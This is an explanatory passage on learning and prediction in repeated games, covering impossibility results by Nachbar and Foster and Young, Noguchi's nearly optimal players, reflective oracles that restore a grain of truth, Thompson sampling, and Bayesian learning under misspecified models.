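| Game | Best guarantee from a definite action | Best guarantee from randomising | Best result when the other responds to a known action |
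|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pennies | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Left or right | 0 | 0.67 | 2 |
| Nachbar's Chicken | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Nachbar's conflict arises at every discount factor when the first number is smaller than the second, as in the top three games. Under Norman's weaker requirement, the conflict is proven only when the last number is smaller than the second, and then only for impatient players. Of these four games, that leaves matching pennies. (In games that meet Nachbar's condition, the conflict also remains at every discount factor if all near-optimal play keeps every action possible after every history.)

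The last column shows whether a player gains or loses by being predictable. A does best in the left-or-right game if B knows that A will choose left, but is certain to lose at matching pennies if B knows what A will play. The conflict between predicting and optimising is therefore most persistent where each side gains by being unpredictable. Many contests over attack and defence have this structure. In the pursuit across three bridges, for example, the fugitive wants to cross where the pursuer isn't waiting.

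Norman also gives an example of successful learning. Two players repeatedly play a coordination game in which they do well only by making the same choice. Each knows that the other's strategy depends on at most a fixed number of the most recent rounds, and initially considers all such strategies equally likely. If that number is large enough, some near-optimal strategies of this kind eventually randomise until the players make the same choice, and then repeat it. Each player then learns to expect the other's choice and has no reason to change its own. The players' beliefs would still fail if they miscoordinated forever, but their strategies make this happen with probability zero.

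This example depends on each player knowing how far back the other's strategy can look. Without a known limit, a strategy that has seemed familiar so far could do something new at any later time.

Norman shows that suitable beliefs exist in coordination games, but players may not hold them. Nachbar considers a game in which both players want their pennies to match and each again expects "always heads", "always tails" or a fair coin. If A opens with heads and B with tails, each switches to the other's last move, and they fail to match again. Each has now seen the other play one heads and one tails, and concludes that the other is tossing a fair coin. If they then stick with their current moves, they never match, even though their interests are identical.

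The Chicken example also remains a problem for exact copies. Two players with the same beliefs and the same deterministic strategy will always make the same choice, and will never learn to predict each other while continuing to optimise. They need to differ in some way, or have a source of randomness, to settle who chooses X.

### Private payoffs and exact indifference

Nachbar's theorem assumes restrictions on the players' beliefs, so it leaves open whether other beliefs would avoid the problem in matching pennies. Foster and Young prove an impossibility result that holds for any beliefs and any way of learning from past moves, in a slightly changed version of the game where neither player knows exactly what the other's payoffs are.

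In the illustration, the players buy each other snacks instead of betting a dollar. A wins an ice cream cone if both pennies show heads and a milk shake if both show tails, while B's prizes are a coke or a bag of chips. Each player knows how much it likes each snack but not how much the other does. Their tastes never change, and they play once a day.

Suppose first that players care only about the current round. If A values a win on heads at 1.02, a win on tails at 0.99 and a loss at 0, then A is indifferent between heads and tails only if it thinks B will play heads with probability 0.99/2.01, or about 0.4925. A strictly prefers heads if its forecast is higher and tails if it is lower. A perfectly rational player randomises only when it is indifferent.

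A's forecast depends on its initial beliefs and on the moves so far, and B's moves can't reveal A's private tastes. After ten rounds there are 4¹⁰ possible records, so A can have at most about a million different forecasts. The forecast at which A would be indifferent between its moves depends on tastes drawn from a continuous range before the game began, so the chance that it exactly equals one of these forecasts is zero. The same is true after any number of rounds, and for B as well, so with probability one neither agent ever randomises.

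Each player therefore chooses heads or tails in every round without randomising. If both forecast well, each gives a high probability to the other's actual move and chooses the best reply to it. But whatever pair of moves they make, one player would have done better with the other move, so at least one of them must have forecast badly in every round. Foster and Young credit the economist James Jordan with the first argument of this kind, which he used to show that such short-sighted players cannot learn to play equilibria that involve randomising.

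Players who care about the future are harder to analyze because they might follow predictable patterns in which each move depends on earlier ones. Foster and Young rule this out in three steps, using a version of the game in which the winner gets 1 and the loser gets −1, so the payoffs add up to nearly zero even after the small changes in tastes.

1. If both players learned to predict each other, there would have to be a long stretch of rounds in which both forecast well. Each can secure close to zero by tossing a coin, and the two payoffs add up to almost nothing. During this stretch, then, neither player can expect to gain much from the rest of the game.
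2. If one player were nearly certain to make a particular move in this stretch, the other would foresee it and expect a sizeable gain. Since neither expects such a gain, both must be randomising in every round of the stretch.
3. To randomise throughout, a player must be indifferent between playing heads for the whole stretch and playing tails for the whole stretch, with optimal play afterwards in both cases. If the stretch is long enough, increasing the player's payoffs from heads always tips the balance towards heads. So, with its other payoffs held fixed, the player is indifferent at no more than one level of payoffs from heads, and the chance of drawing exactly that level is zero.

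The theorem applies to finite two-player games that are *zero-sum* (one player's gain is the other's loss) and in which every Nash equilibrium gives every action a positive probability. Before play begins, a small random amount is added once to each payoff, drawn independently from a continuous distribution on a bounded interval. The players know the distribution but see only their own payoffs. They are perfectly rational, may have any discount factors below one, and learn only from observed moves. If the interval is small enough, then for almost every draw of the payoffs, with probability one, at least one player never learns to predict the other and play never settles close to a Nash equilibrium.

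Matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors both qualify, and in both, again, a player would lose by becoming predictable. Foster and Young note that the conclusion still holds if one adds actions that no player would ever choose, or more players who each have a dominant action.

They also state a much broader but weaker result. If the random amounts are normally distributed, then in any finite game there is some positive probability that somebody never learns to predict. This is because a normal distribution has no upper limit, so the random amounts could turn any game into something like matching pennies. The chance of that can be tiny. In the standard prisoner's dilemma, one player would have to start preferring cooperation against a cooperator, reversing a gap of 2, and the other would have to start preferring cooperation against a defector, reversing a gap of 1. If the random amounts have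 a standard deviation of 0.1, these are events of about 14 and 7 standard deviations. The broader result therefore gives little reason to expect prediction failures in the prisoner's dilemma.

Even in matching pennies, the failure is judged by a demanding standard. A forecast counts as bad if it gives B a 50 per cent chance of playing heads when B's private tastes make B certain to play tails. Someone who knew how B's tastes determine its moves, but not what those tastes are, might do no better. Game theorists call this *purification*, because definite ("pure") choices based on private information look random to anyone without that information. As *Belief Learning* explains, each player keeps learning about the other's payoffs, but never enough to work out what the other will do. The frequencies of heads and tails can still approach those of the equilibrium.

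### Players that are only nearly optimal

Foster and Young's proof depends on players who always choose the action with the higher expected payoff, however small the difference. If such a player thinks its opponent will play heads with probability 50.1 per cent, it may play heads for certain, and at 49.9 per cent it may play tails for certain. A tiny error in one player's forecast can therefore make the other's forecast completely wrong.

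Noguchi (2006), in *Bayesian Learning with Bounded Rationality*, replaces these players with ones who change their behaviour gradually. Each always gives every action at least a small probability, and favours an action more strongly the more it expects to gain from it. One standard formula of this type, for a player who looks only one round ahead, sets the probability of heads at

1/(1 + e^(−κd)),

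where d is the expected advantage of heads over tails and κ measures how sharply the player responds. Let κ be 10 in ordinary matching pennies. If A thinks B has a 51 per cent chance of playing heads, then d is 0.02 and A plays heads 55 per cent of the time. If A thinks the chance is 90 per cent, it plays heads more than 99.9 per cent of the time. By A's own estimate, this costs it less than 0.03 a round compared with exact optimisation. Forecasts near one half now lead to behaviour near one half, so both players' forecasts can be nearly right at once.

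Noguchi shows that there are prior beliefs with which such players learn to predict each other to any chosen degree of accuracy, without needing to know each other's payoffs or discount factors. The published version, *Bayesian Learning, Smooth Approximate Optimal Behavior, and Convergence to ε‐Nash Equilibrium* (Noguchi, 2015), proves that a single set of priors, one for each player, leads to an ε-Nash equilibrium in any finite game with slightly perturbed payoffs and at any discount factor below one. This includes matching pennies, so Foster and Young's impossibility theorem does not extend to players who are only nearly optimal.

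Nachbar's theorem does extend to them. Noguchi reconciles the two results by pointing out that Nachbar requires a player to be able to learn its opponent's strategy whichever of its own listed strategies it uses, including ones it would never choose. Noguchi's players only have to learn what happens when they use the strategies they actually choose. For any learnable set of opposing strategies, Noguchi constructs priors with which players approximately learn every strategy in the set and also learn the other players' actual behaviour.

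Approximate equilibrium may be the most we can expect in general. Besides his six-player game, Levy constructed a second example in which the false beliefs come from uncertainty about payoffs. Each player has one of finitely many possible types, and the players start in an equilibrium of the game with unknown types. For some combinations of types, their play never comes to resemble an exact equilibrium of the game they are actually playing. In both examples, play can still reach an approximate equilibrium.

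It is harder to explain why anyone would have the priors that Noguchi constructs. They build on a procedure, which Foster and Young developed in later work, in which a player keeps a working hypothesis about its opponent, tests it against past play, and searches at random for a new one when it fails. Norman observes that this procedure becomes rational in Noguchi's model because each player's priors already account for the effects of the others testing and searching too. The theorem shows that equally capable players can have beliefs that cover each other's behaviour closely enough, even in games that reward unpredictability, but not that players who formed their beliefs separately would arrive at such beliefs.

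## Reflective oracles: a construction that restores the grain of truth

Noguchi's players avoid the impossibility theorems by being slightly less than optimal. Another approach keeps the players exactly optimal but gives them a better way to predict each other. Two players that run each other's programs never finish, but they could instead consult an *oracle*, an imaginary device that reports in a single step what a program will do.

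A player with a *halting oracle*, which reports whether an ordinary program will ever stop, can predict any ordinary program. But Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) point out in *Reflective Oracles* that this player cannot in general predict another player that also has a halting oracle. Their alternative, a *reflective oracle*, answers questions about programs that can consult the same oracle.

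### The query and the rule for answering

A query names a program, an input (usually the history of the game so far), a possible output a and a probability p. It asks whether the program outputs a with probability greater than p. The rule for answering is:

- if the program's probability of a is above p, the oracle answers yes
- if it is below p, the oracle answers no
- if it is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random, with any odds.

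An agent can measure a probability with a series of queries, asking first about ½, then about ¼ or ¾ depending on the answer, and so on. Ten queries narrow the probability to a range about 0.001 wide. The agent never runs the other program, so there is no endless chain of simulations.

The oracle could not exist if it were not allowed to answer at random. Consider a program that asks the oracle whether the program is more likely to output heads than tails, then outputs whichever the oracle indicates is less likely. (A program can contain a full description of itself, so it can ask this.) Suppose the oracle answers "heads is more likely" with probability r. The program then outputs heads with probability 1 − r. If r is less than ½, heads is in fact more likely, so the oracle should always give that answer and r should be 1. If r is more than ½, heads is less likely, so r should be 0. Only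 r = ½ is consistent. The program then outputs heads exactly half the time, which is the one case where the rule lets the oracle answer at random. Leike and colleagues note that every reflective oracle must answer this query with even odds.

This program resembles the contrary opponent that defeats any computable forecaster. It cannot defeat the oracle, because the oracle can only answer its question about itself with a fair coin toss, so a forecast of one half for its next move is correct.

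Some programs run forever without producing an output. Suppose a program outputs heads with probability 0.3 and tails with probability 0.5, and otherwise never stops. The oracle may assign heads any probability from 0.3 to 0.5, and it assigns the rest to tails. In the version that Wyeth and colleagues use, the oracle must use the same probability for every query about that program, so every program corresponds to a complete strategy. The freedom to choose a probability also limits the oracle's power. Leike and colleagues prove that no program can use a reflective oracle to work out whether other programs halt.

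### Why such an oracle exists

It is easy to find a consistent answer for one contrary program, but hard to answer every query about every program consistently when the programs can all query the oracle about each other.

We can describe a candidate oracle by a list that gives its probability of answering yes to each query. The list determines how every program behaves, and the programs' behaviour determines which lists of answers would be correct. A reflective oracle is a list that is correct for the behaviour it produces, which mathematicians call a *fixed point*. Fallenstein and colleagues use an infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to prove that one exists. The theorem applies only if the correct answers don't jump as the programs' behaviour changes. They would jump at p if the oracle had to answer yes when the queried probability was above p and no otherwise.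 Letting the oracle answer yes with any probability when the queried probability is exactly p avoids this.

The same paper connects these fixed points to Nash equilibria. If a finite set of programs each consult the oracle a limited number of times, and only about each other, one can construct a game whose equilibria give the oracle's answers. The game for the contrary program above needs three players.

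### Choosing with a single query

Fallenstein and colleagues apply the oracle to games that agents play once. Each agent makes its choice with one query. To choose between heads and tails, it writes a program that outputs heads with probability

½ + ½ (u(heads) − u(tails)),

where u is the agent's expected payoff on a scale from 0 to 1. It then asks whether this probability is above ½. The answer is yes if heads is better and no if tails is better. If they are equally good, the oracle may answer at random, and either move is optimal.

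In matching pennies, this formula simplifies. A wants to match, so its program outputs heads with the same probability as B plays heads. B wants to differ, so its program outputs heads with the same probability as A plays tails. If B were more likely to play heads than tails, the oracle would have to return heads for A and therefore tails for B, a contradiction. A similar contradiction follows if B leans towards tails, or if A leans either way. The only consistent answers have both players choosing heads with probability one half, which is the equilibrium. The randomness comes from the oracle rather than from the players.

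In the prisoner's dilemma with the standard payoffs, by contrast, the corresponding program outputs "defect" with a probability between 0.6 and 0.7, whatever the other player does. The oracle therefore always answers yes, and both players defect. They predict each other perfectly but still get a payoff of only 1 each. Like Kalai and Lehrer's players, they do not treat their own choices as evidence about the other's choice.

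In general, agents that choose this way play a Nash equilibrium exactly when the oracle answers their queries correctly. For every Nash equilibrium of a game, there is also a reflective oracle that leads the agents to play it, so a game with several equilibria has several possible oracles.

### A class that contains its own best responses

For a grain of truth, each player needs a prior over many strategies, and its best response to that prior must be a strategy that the other players consider possible. Leike and colleagues point out that this easily fails. For example, if we add tit-for-tat to the list of grim triggers, the list no longer contains its own best responses.

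Wyeth and colleagues fix a reflective oracle and consider every strategy that a program can carry out using the oracle. This class includes all ordinary computable strategies, such as tit-for-tat, grim trigger and unconditional cooperation. The class is countable because there are only countably many programs, so a prior can give each strategy a positive weight, for example one that halves with every extra bit in the program's length.

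A player with such a prior expects its opponent to behave like a weighted average of the whole class. Wyeth and colleagues show that the class contains a strategy, ζ, that can play the part of this average. It *dominates* the class, meaning that for every strategy π in the class there is a constant c > 0 such that

ζ(x) ≥ c · π(x)

for every possible record of moves x. This is the same inequality that limited a learner's total error to ln(1/w), with c in place of w. A player that forecasts with ζ therefore learns to predict any opponent in the class.

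Showing that ζ itself belongs to the class takes some care. To forecast the next move, a program divides the probability of the record with that move added by the probability of the record so far. With some natural weights, a program can only approximate these probabilities from below, and dividing by too low a number makes the result too high. The program for ζ avoids this by querying the oracle for the probability that ζ assigns to the record so far, and dividing by that. It queries the oracle about itself but never runs itself, and its queries cover only moves that have already happened.

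The last step is to find a best response to these beliefs within the class. A program with the oracle can estimate the value of each move to any precision by planning far enough ahead that discounting makes later rewards negligible. But estimates cannot show that two moves are exactly equal in value, so a program that kept refining them until one move was clearly better might run forever. The single-query method avoids this problem by having the agent ask the oracle which of two moves is better, and the oracle picks one if they tie. With more than two moves, the agent compares them one pair at a time.

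Each player's best response is therefore in the class, and each player's beliefs cover the whole class. By Kalai and Lehrer's theorem, play then comes close to an ε-Nash equilibrium in any repeated game with computable payoffs, if the players know the game and see each other's moves. In matching pennies, players who care little about the future eventually choose heads about half the time. Wyeth and colleagues find this surprising because a Bayesian player always has a best response that does not randomise. That response may lie outside the class, however, and the best response inside the class uses the oracle's random answers.

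The theorem does not determine which equilibrium the players reach. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the outcome depends on their priors, as it did with the grim triggers, and on the oracle.

### From the 2016 paper to the 2025 paper

Later in 2015, according to Wyeth and colleagues, Fallenstein, Taylor and Nate Soares extended the oracle to agents that act over many rounds. In 2016, Leike and colleagues applied it to the grain of truth problem and showed that Bayesian agents can have a grain of truth even when their environment contains other Bayesian agents of equal power. They also claimed that convergence in known repeated games follows immediately from Kalai and Lehrer's theorem.

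Wyeth and colleagues, who include two of the three 2016 authors, conclude that the earlier paper had not fully proved that last claim. It did not construct the class of strategies explicitly or show that the class met the theorem's conditions. The 2025 paper does both. It also drops a condition in the 2016 paper, that every agent must know the others are Bayesian. Finally, it extends the oracle from programs with two possible outputs to programs with any finite number, which makes it easier to handle players with different sets of actions. (*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* constructs a related oracle for agents that also predict their own actions.)

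### How the class avoids the impossibility theorems

The class meets most of Nachbar's requirements. Players learn to predict every strategy in it, and it contains their best responses and the evil twin of every strategy. But it violates what Wyeth and colleagues call *purity*, the requirement that each randomising strategy have a deterministic counterpart that makes only moves the original might make.

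To show this, they number all the programs and construct a strategy that in round t queries the oracle about whether program t is more likely to play heads or tails, then plays the less likely move. If program t is deterministic, the strategy always plays the opposite move in that round. Every deterministic strategy in the class therefore makes at least one move that this strategy would never make. In the round matching the strategy's own number, the query is about the strategy itself and the oracle's answer is random, so the strategy randomises, playing heads with probability one half.

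Violating purity seems a reasonable way to avoid Nachbar's impossibility result. Nachbar's conditions were meant to stop players from ruling out simple strategies, and the deterministic strategies missing from this class are not simple. Leike and colleagues note that a deterministic optimal strategy always exists, but that a program with access to the oracle typically cannot compute it.

Foster and Young's short-sighted players never randomise, because their forecasts never exactly equal the point of indifference (about 0.4925 for player A in the game of snacks). With a reflective oracle, part of the weight in A's beliefs belongs to programs that never produce a move, and the oracle determines how that weight is split between heads and tails. If the programs that do produce a move contribute 0.44 to the probability of heads and 0.46 to the probability of tails, the oracle can set A's forecast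 of heads anywhere from 0.44 to 0.54, including exactly at the point of indifference.

The two results also assume different kinds of payoffs. Foster and Young add random amounts drawn from a continuous range, so almost every possible payoff is one that no program can compute, even with the oracle. Wyeth and colleagues' construction covers only the countably many payoffs that a program can compute. This restriction is mild in practice because real machines store payoffs to limited precision.

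The oracle's adjustments are much harder to accept. A stays close to indifference only if B plays heads about 49.25 per cent of the time. That number depends on A's private payoffs, which B does not know, yet the oracle's random answers to B's queries will eventually be yes at about that rate. In effect, the oracle gives each player just enough information about the other's payoffs to keep the two in equilibrium, and Foster and Young's players have nothing that could do this.

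### Learning the game as well as the players

So far the players have known what game they are playing. Without that knowledge, a Bayesian agent may never find out that a different strategy would do better, even if its prior contains a grain of truth.

Leike and colleagues give an example in which two agents play matching pennies without knowing the game, or even that there is another player. A repeats the sequence heads, heads, tails, while B always plays heads. A wins two thirds of the rounds and B wins the rest. A could win every round by always playing heads, and B could win every round by playing the opposite of A's sequence. Neither tries anything new, because each has a *dogmatic prior*, which gives a high probability to the hypothesis that departing from the current plan leads to a payoff of zero forever. An agent that follows its plan sees no evidence against this hypothesis.

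Even a moderate fear of ruin can stop an agent from changing its plan. Suppose A thinks a new plan would either win every round or ruin A permanently. A expects two thirds of a point per round from its current plan, so a one in three chance of ruin is enough to stop it from switching. An agent that is already doing badly has less to lose, so it will accept a greater risk. B earns only a third of a point per round, so it would take a two in three chance of ruin to stop B.

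*Thompson sampling* makes agents explore more. The agent picks one of its hypotheses at random, according to their current probabilities, and acts as if it were true, instead of averaging over all of them. It has to follow that hypothesis long enough to cover most of the future it cares about before it updates its beliefs and picks again. With a discount factor of 0.9, the next 7 rounds carry just over half of the weight it places on future rewards, and the next 44 carry 99 per cent. The agent gradually increases the share it covers, so it follows each new hypothesis for longer.

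The player in the earlier example never tried cooperating because it saw only a 5 per cent chance that its opponent would reciprocate. About once in 20 periods, a Thompson sampler with the same beliefs will pick the hypothesis that the opponent reciprocates, cooperate, and discover that the hypothesis is true.

Leike and colleagues' main convergence theorem applies to any number of agents in any computable environment, even if the agents do not know the rules or how many others there are. If they all use Thompson sampling with the same oracle, then for every ε > 0, the probability that a given agent is playing an ε-best response approaches 1. Wyeth and colleagues add that the prior weights must sum to one and that a program with the oracle must be able to compute them to any chosen precision. As in Kalai and Lehrer's theorem, the agents generally do not learn how the others would react to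 moves that never occur.

The theorem gives no time bound, which matters to an agent that discounts the future. If each period lasts only 7 rounds, the Thompson sampler in the example waits an average of 133 rounds before it first tries cooperating. At a discount factor of 0.9, the rounds after that together carry less than a millionth of the total weight in its discounted payoff.

### Exploration when mistakes are permanent

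Exploring can also destroy valuable cooperation. Suppose A is cooperating with a grim-trigger player, and believes with 95 per cent probability that its opponent plays grim trigger and with 5 per cent that it always cooperates. Both types of opponent cooperate as long as A does, so A's probabilities do not change. At a discount factor of 0.9, continuing to cooperate is worth 3. Defecting is worth 5 against the unconditional cooperator but only 1.4 against grim trigger, for an average of 1.58. A Bayes-optimal player therefore keeps cooperating.

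A Thompson sampler picks the unconditional cooperator in one period out of 20 on average, and will probably do so within the first 14 periods. When it does, it defects and triggers permanent retaliation. After that it earns 1 per round instead of the 3 it could have kept earning.

This outcome counts as a success under the convergence theorem, because the theorem compares the agent's strategy with the best one available *from the current history onward*. Once the opponent has started to defect forever, the best response is to defect too. An agent that has completely ruined its prospects would also count as successful, because every strategy is then equally good.

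A stricter standard is *regret*, the amount by which an agent's total reward falls short of what the best strategy would have earned from the start. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) shows that the average regret per round shrinks to zero under Thompson sampling, but the proof assumes that agents can recover from their mistakes. Grim trigger violates this assumption, and so does a rival that an agent attacks just to find out whether it would retaliate. Exploring may therefore destroy cooperation that an agent already has, but an agent that doesn't explore may miss chances to cooperate.

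### Computing the oracle

A reflective oracle is not computable, but Leike and colleagues show that an ordinary program can approximate one. The program lists all possible queries and starts with answers to the first few, rounded to a coarse grid of probabilities. It checks these answers by running the programs the queries are about for a limited number of steps. If the answers are consistent, it adds another query, makes the grid finer and runs the programs for longer. If it finds no consistent way to continue, it goes back and changes an earlier answer. Each stage has only finitely many options, so the program changes its answer to each query only finitely many times, apart from ever smaller refinements.

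This makes the oracle *limit-computable*, which is a weak guarantee. A program that approximates a reflective oracle might have to change its current answers because of a later inconsistency, so unlike a program that computes the digits of π, it cannot stop at any point and bound its error. Leike and colleagues acknowledge that we do not know how long the approximation has to run before its answers are close to correct.

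The search is also enormous. With k queries and a grid of 2ᵏ + 1 possible probabilities, there are (2ᵏ + 1)ᵏ possible sets of answers, or about 10³⁰ for the first ten queries. An agent could use ten queries measuring one probability to within a thousandth. So although the construction shows that equally capable agents can have consistent beliefs about each other, it does not give them a practical way to form those beliefs.

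### Sharing the oracle

The theorems also require every agent to consult the same oracle, a problem that faster computers would not remove. The left-or-right game, for example, has three equilibria: both agents choose left, both choose right, or each chooses left with probability one third. Different reflective oracles lead to each of these. If A's oracle selects left and B's selects right, each expects the other to make the same choice as itself, and both get nothing.

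A shared oracle thus settles in advance which equilibrium the agents will play in every game they could face. This arguably assumes away much of the problem. Agents that meet for the first time may have conflicting ideas about which equilibrium to play, and a realistic theory would have to explain how they reach agreement, perhaps by negotiating. Replacing the oracle with a computable approximation would not help, because there are probably many approximations too. Two copies of the same program would share an approximation, but separately designed agents might not.

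The grain-of-truth failure can also return when agents use different oracles. Wyeth and colleagues show that for any strategy, some reflective oracle allows a program to play it. The oracle can take a program that never produces a move and fill in its behaviour to match the strategy. But no single oracle can do this for every strategy, because there are uncountably many strategies and only countably many programs. Whatever oracle A uses, some strategies are missing from its class, and an opponent with a different oracle could be playing one of them.

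Wyeth and colleagues raise the same doubt about their own solution, calling the shared oracle a critical assumption that they find hard to justify. They speculate that it might be reasonable for members of a common culture, or for the parts of a single mind. They also expect their convergence results to hold when the rest of the environment does not use an oracle, as long as its behaviour is still in the agent's class. Every reflective oracle's class contains all the ordinary computable strategies, so an agent with an oracle is guaranteed a grain of truth against any opponent that plays one of these, but not against an equally capable opponent that uses a different oracle.

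## What agents do when their hypotheses leave out the truth

An agent without a grain of truth still updates by Bayes' rule and chooses whatever looks best under its updated beliefs. Statisticians have known since the 1960s that such beliefs tend to concentrate on the hypotheses closest to the truth, as measured by KL divergence. The agent's behavior then depends a great deal on which hypotheses it started with.

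### Settling on the least bad hypothesis

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that under certain conditions a learner's probability eventually concentrates on the hypotheses with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth, even if all the hypotheses are false. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, proved a similar result for models with infinitely many parameters.

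Suppose an opponent cooperates in a random half of all rounds, and the agent thinks the rate must be either 30 or 60 per cent. Each cooperation doubles the odds in favour of 60 per cent, and each defection multiplies them by 4/7. If the odds start even, a typical hundred rounds, with fifty of each, brings them to about 800 to 1. The divergence from the truth is 0.020 nats per round for the 60 per cent hypothesis and 0.087 for the 30 per cent hypothesis. The gap adds up to 6.7 nats over a hundred rounds, and e^6.7 is roughly 800.

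The agent is now almost certain of something false. Its confidence reflects how much better one hypothesis has fit the data than the other, not how well it fits. Jewson (2026) notes in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* that a misspecified learner's stated margins of error are unreliable for this reason, and that more data generally does not help. A common repair is to weaken each update by raising the probabilities in Bayes' rule to a power below one. With a power of one half, the odds after a hundred rounds would be 28 to 1 instead of 800 to 1, but the agent would still converge on the same false hypothesis.

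Two false hypotheses can also be equally far from the truth. If the other agent cooperates half the time and the hypotheses are 40 and 60 per cent, each cooperation multiplies the odds in favour of 60 per cent by 1.5, and each defection divides them by 1.5. After 10,000 rounds, the odds will favour one hypothesis by more than 100 to 1 in about nine cases out of ten, purely by chance. Yet the favoured hypothesis will keep changing forever. Berk also gave an example in which the learner's probabilities never converge. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) describes an even worse case, found by Grünwald and Langford, in which a learner with an infinite-dimensional model keeps most of its probability on a bad hypothesis forever, though not always the same one.

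The hypothesis closest to the truth in Berk's sense may not be the closest in any practical sense. Suppose a rival attacks in 1 per cent of rounds, and the agent thinks the rate is either 10 per cent or one in a billion. The second figure is nearer the truth in percentage points. But a single attack multiplies the odds in favour of 10 per cent by a hundred million, while a peaceful round reduces them by only a tenth. A typical hundred rounds, with one attack, multiplies those odds by about 3,000. The agent will eventually be sure that its rival attacks ten times as often as it does.

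### When the agent's own actions shape the evidence

In these examples the opponent behaves the same way whatever the agent does. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, extend Berk's idea to players who learn from the results of their own actions. Leaving out the private signals in their full version, they measure how badly a hypothesis θ fits by

K(σ, θ) = Σₓ σ(x) · D(x, θ).

Here σ(x) is the probability that the player chooses action x, and D(x, θ) is the divergence between the true distribution of results after x and the distribution that θ predicts. Because σ(x) is zero for an action the player never takes, a hypothesis can be completely wrong about that action and still fit perfectly.

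In a *Berk–Nash equilibrium*, each player's strategy is optimal given its beliefs, and those beliefs give weight only to hypotheses that minimize K. A Nash equilibrium instead requires the beliefs to be correct. If the hypotheses include the truth, a Berk–Nash equilibrium is a subjective equilibrium, in which players can be wrong only about moves they never try.

In one of Esponda and Pouzo's examples, a seller can charge 2 or 10. On average she sells 34 units at the low price and 2 at the high price, so she earns 68 or 20. She believes that sales fall in a straight line as the price rises, but none of the lines she considers matches average sales at both prices. If she always charges 2, her best-fitting line predicts sales of 10 at the high price, so she expects to earn 100 by raising it. If she always charges 10, every line that fits makes the low price look better. In the only equilibrium,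 she charges 2 with probability 35/36. Her best-fitting line then predicts 6.7 sales at the high price, and both prices appear to bring in 66.7.

Esponda and Pouzo prove that an equilibrium exists in every finite game that meets their technical conditions. Players' behaviour may never settle down, but they prove that if it does, it settles on an equilibrium, at least when small random disturbances affect the payoffs. Their basic model assumes that each player maximises its current payoff and thinks the environment is unchanging, though they extend the result to some players who plan ahead.

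A false model can still lead to a good choice. In another of their examples, a worker's tax rate rises with her income, but she believes the rate on each extra unit of income is constant. If she takes her average rate to be this constant rate, she underestimates the tax on extra income and works too much. If she instead fits a straight line to the tax she has paid at different incomes, she works exactly the right amount, because the line has the right slope around the income she earns even though it misdescribes the tax system.

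Other false models make people harsher than they should be. Esponda and Pouzo describe an instructor whose students perform well or badly purely by chance. A student who has just done badly will usually do better next time whatever the instructor says, and one who has just done well will usually do worse. An instructor who overlooks this, and mostly criticises bad performances and praises good ones, concludes that criticism works and praise does harm. In equilibrium, the instructor criticises even some above-average performances.

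### Tit-for-tat seen through two false models

An agent can misread a cooperative opponent in much the same way. Esponda and Pouzo's theorems do not strictly cover the repeated prisoner's dilemma, because they leave out players who try to influence each other's later moves, but we can work out the results directly.

Suppose an agent believes that its opponent cooperates at some fixed rate θ, whatever the agent does. It expects 3θ from cooperating and 5θ + (1 − θ), or 1 + 4θ, from defecting. Defecting is better by 1 + θ, which is positive for every θ, so no evidence about θ would make the agent cooperate. The advantage also grows with θ, so evidence that the opponent cooperates more often makes the agent expect to gain more by defecting.

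The opponent in fact plays tit-for-tat. It cooperates once and then copies the agent's defections. If the agent initially considers every value of θ equally likely, its estimate of θ after n rounds is 2/(n + 2), or 17 per cent after ten rounds and 2 per cent after a hundred. The agent concludes that the opponent is hostile, although the opponent is only copying it. From the second round on, the hypothesis θ = 0 predicts every move correctly.

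The agent would not discover its mistake by cooperating occasionally. If it cooperated in a random 10 per cent of rounds, so would tit-for-tat, and the agent would estimate θ at 10 per cent. If it cooperates at a rate x, its long-run average payoff is 1 + 3x − x², which rises steadily from 1 to 3 as x goes from 0 to 1. The agent would therefore gain from any lasting increase in its rate of cooperation, even though it believes that each cooperative move lowers its payoff by 1 + x.

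A second agent has only one hypothesis, that its opponent plays grim trigger. By the earlier calculation, it cooperates whenever its discount factor δ is at least one half. Its actual opponent, tit-for-tat, cooperates in return, and each earns 3 a round forever. This agent is just as misspecified as the first one, because its hypotheses also leave out tit-for-tat.

The agent's mistake would matter only if something went wrong. Suppose the agent defects once by accident. It expects permanent retaliation, so it defects from then on, and tit-for-tat copies every defection. Returning to cooperation would have been worth 2.7 at a discount factor of 0.9, but the agent gets 1 and sees exactly what it expected. If an opponent defected first, the agent would have seen an event to which it gave zero probability, and Bayes' rule does not specify what to believe after that. Esponda and Pouzo's conditions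 rule out this kind of model.

The two agents behave differently because their hypothesis classes omit different kinds of opponents. The fixed-rate agent's class leaves out every opponent that responds to the agent's actions, so the agent expects no future benefit from cooperating. The grim-trigger agent overestimates how much it would lose by defecting, because its class leaves out every opponent that forgives.

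Two agents that share one of these models can make it true by acting on it. When two fixed-rate agents meet, both always defect, so each is right to think that the other will defect no matter what it does, and each earns 1 a round. When two sufficiently patient agents that each expect grim trigger meet, both play grim trigger, so each is right about the other. They cooperate forever, and each earns 3 a round.

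### Priors that make an agent afraid to deviate

An agent whose hypotheses include the truth can behave just as badly if its prior makes exploration seem too dangerous to try. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that a dogmatic prior can control the behaviour of even an idealised learner like AIXI.

The construction works for any computable strategy π. It starts with an ordinary prior over all computable environments and adds one more environment. The new environment matches the agent's average expectation under the ordinary prior as long as the agent follows π, but gives zero reward forever once the agent first departs from π. The construction then gives this environment 1/ε times the combined weight of all the others. With ε = 0.01, it has about 99 per cent of the total weight.

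While the agent follows π, the added environment and the ordinary prior predict the same observations, so the agent never shifts weight between them. If rewards range from 0 to 1, departing from π can earn at most 1 per round, and only in the case that the agent considers 1 per cent likely, so the departure is worth less than 0.01. The agent will follow π as long as it expects to earn more than 0.01 by doing so.

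This can trap an agent in either defection or cooperation. If π is "always defect", the agent keeps defecting against tit-for-tat and never finds out that it could have cooperated. If π is "always cooperate", it keeps cooperating with an opponent that defects in nine rounds out of ten. With the usual payoffs, it then earns 0.3 a round, although it could earn 1.4 by defecting.

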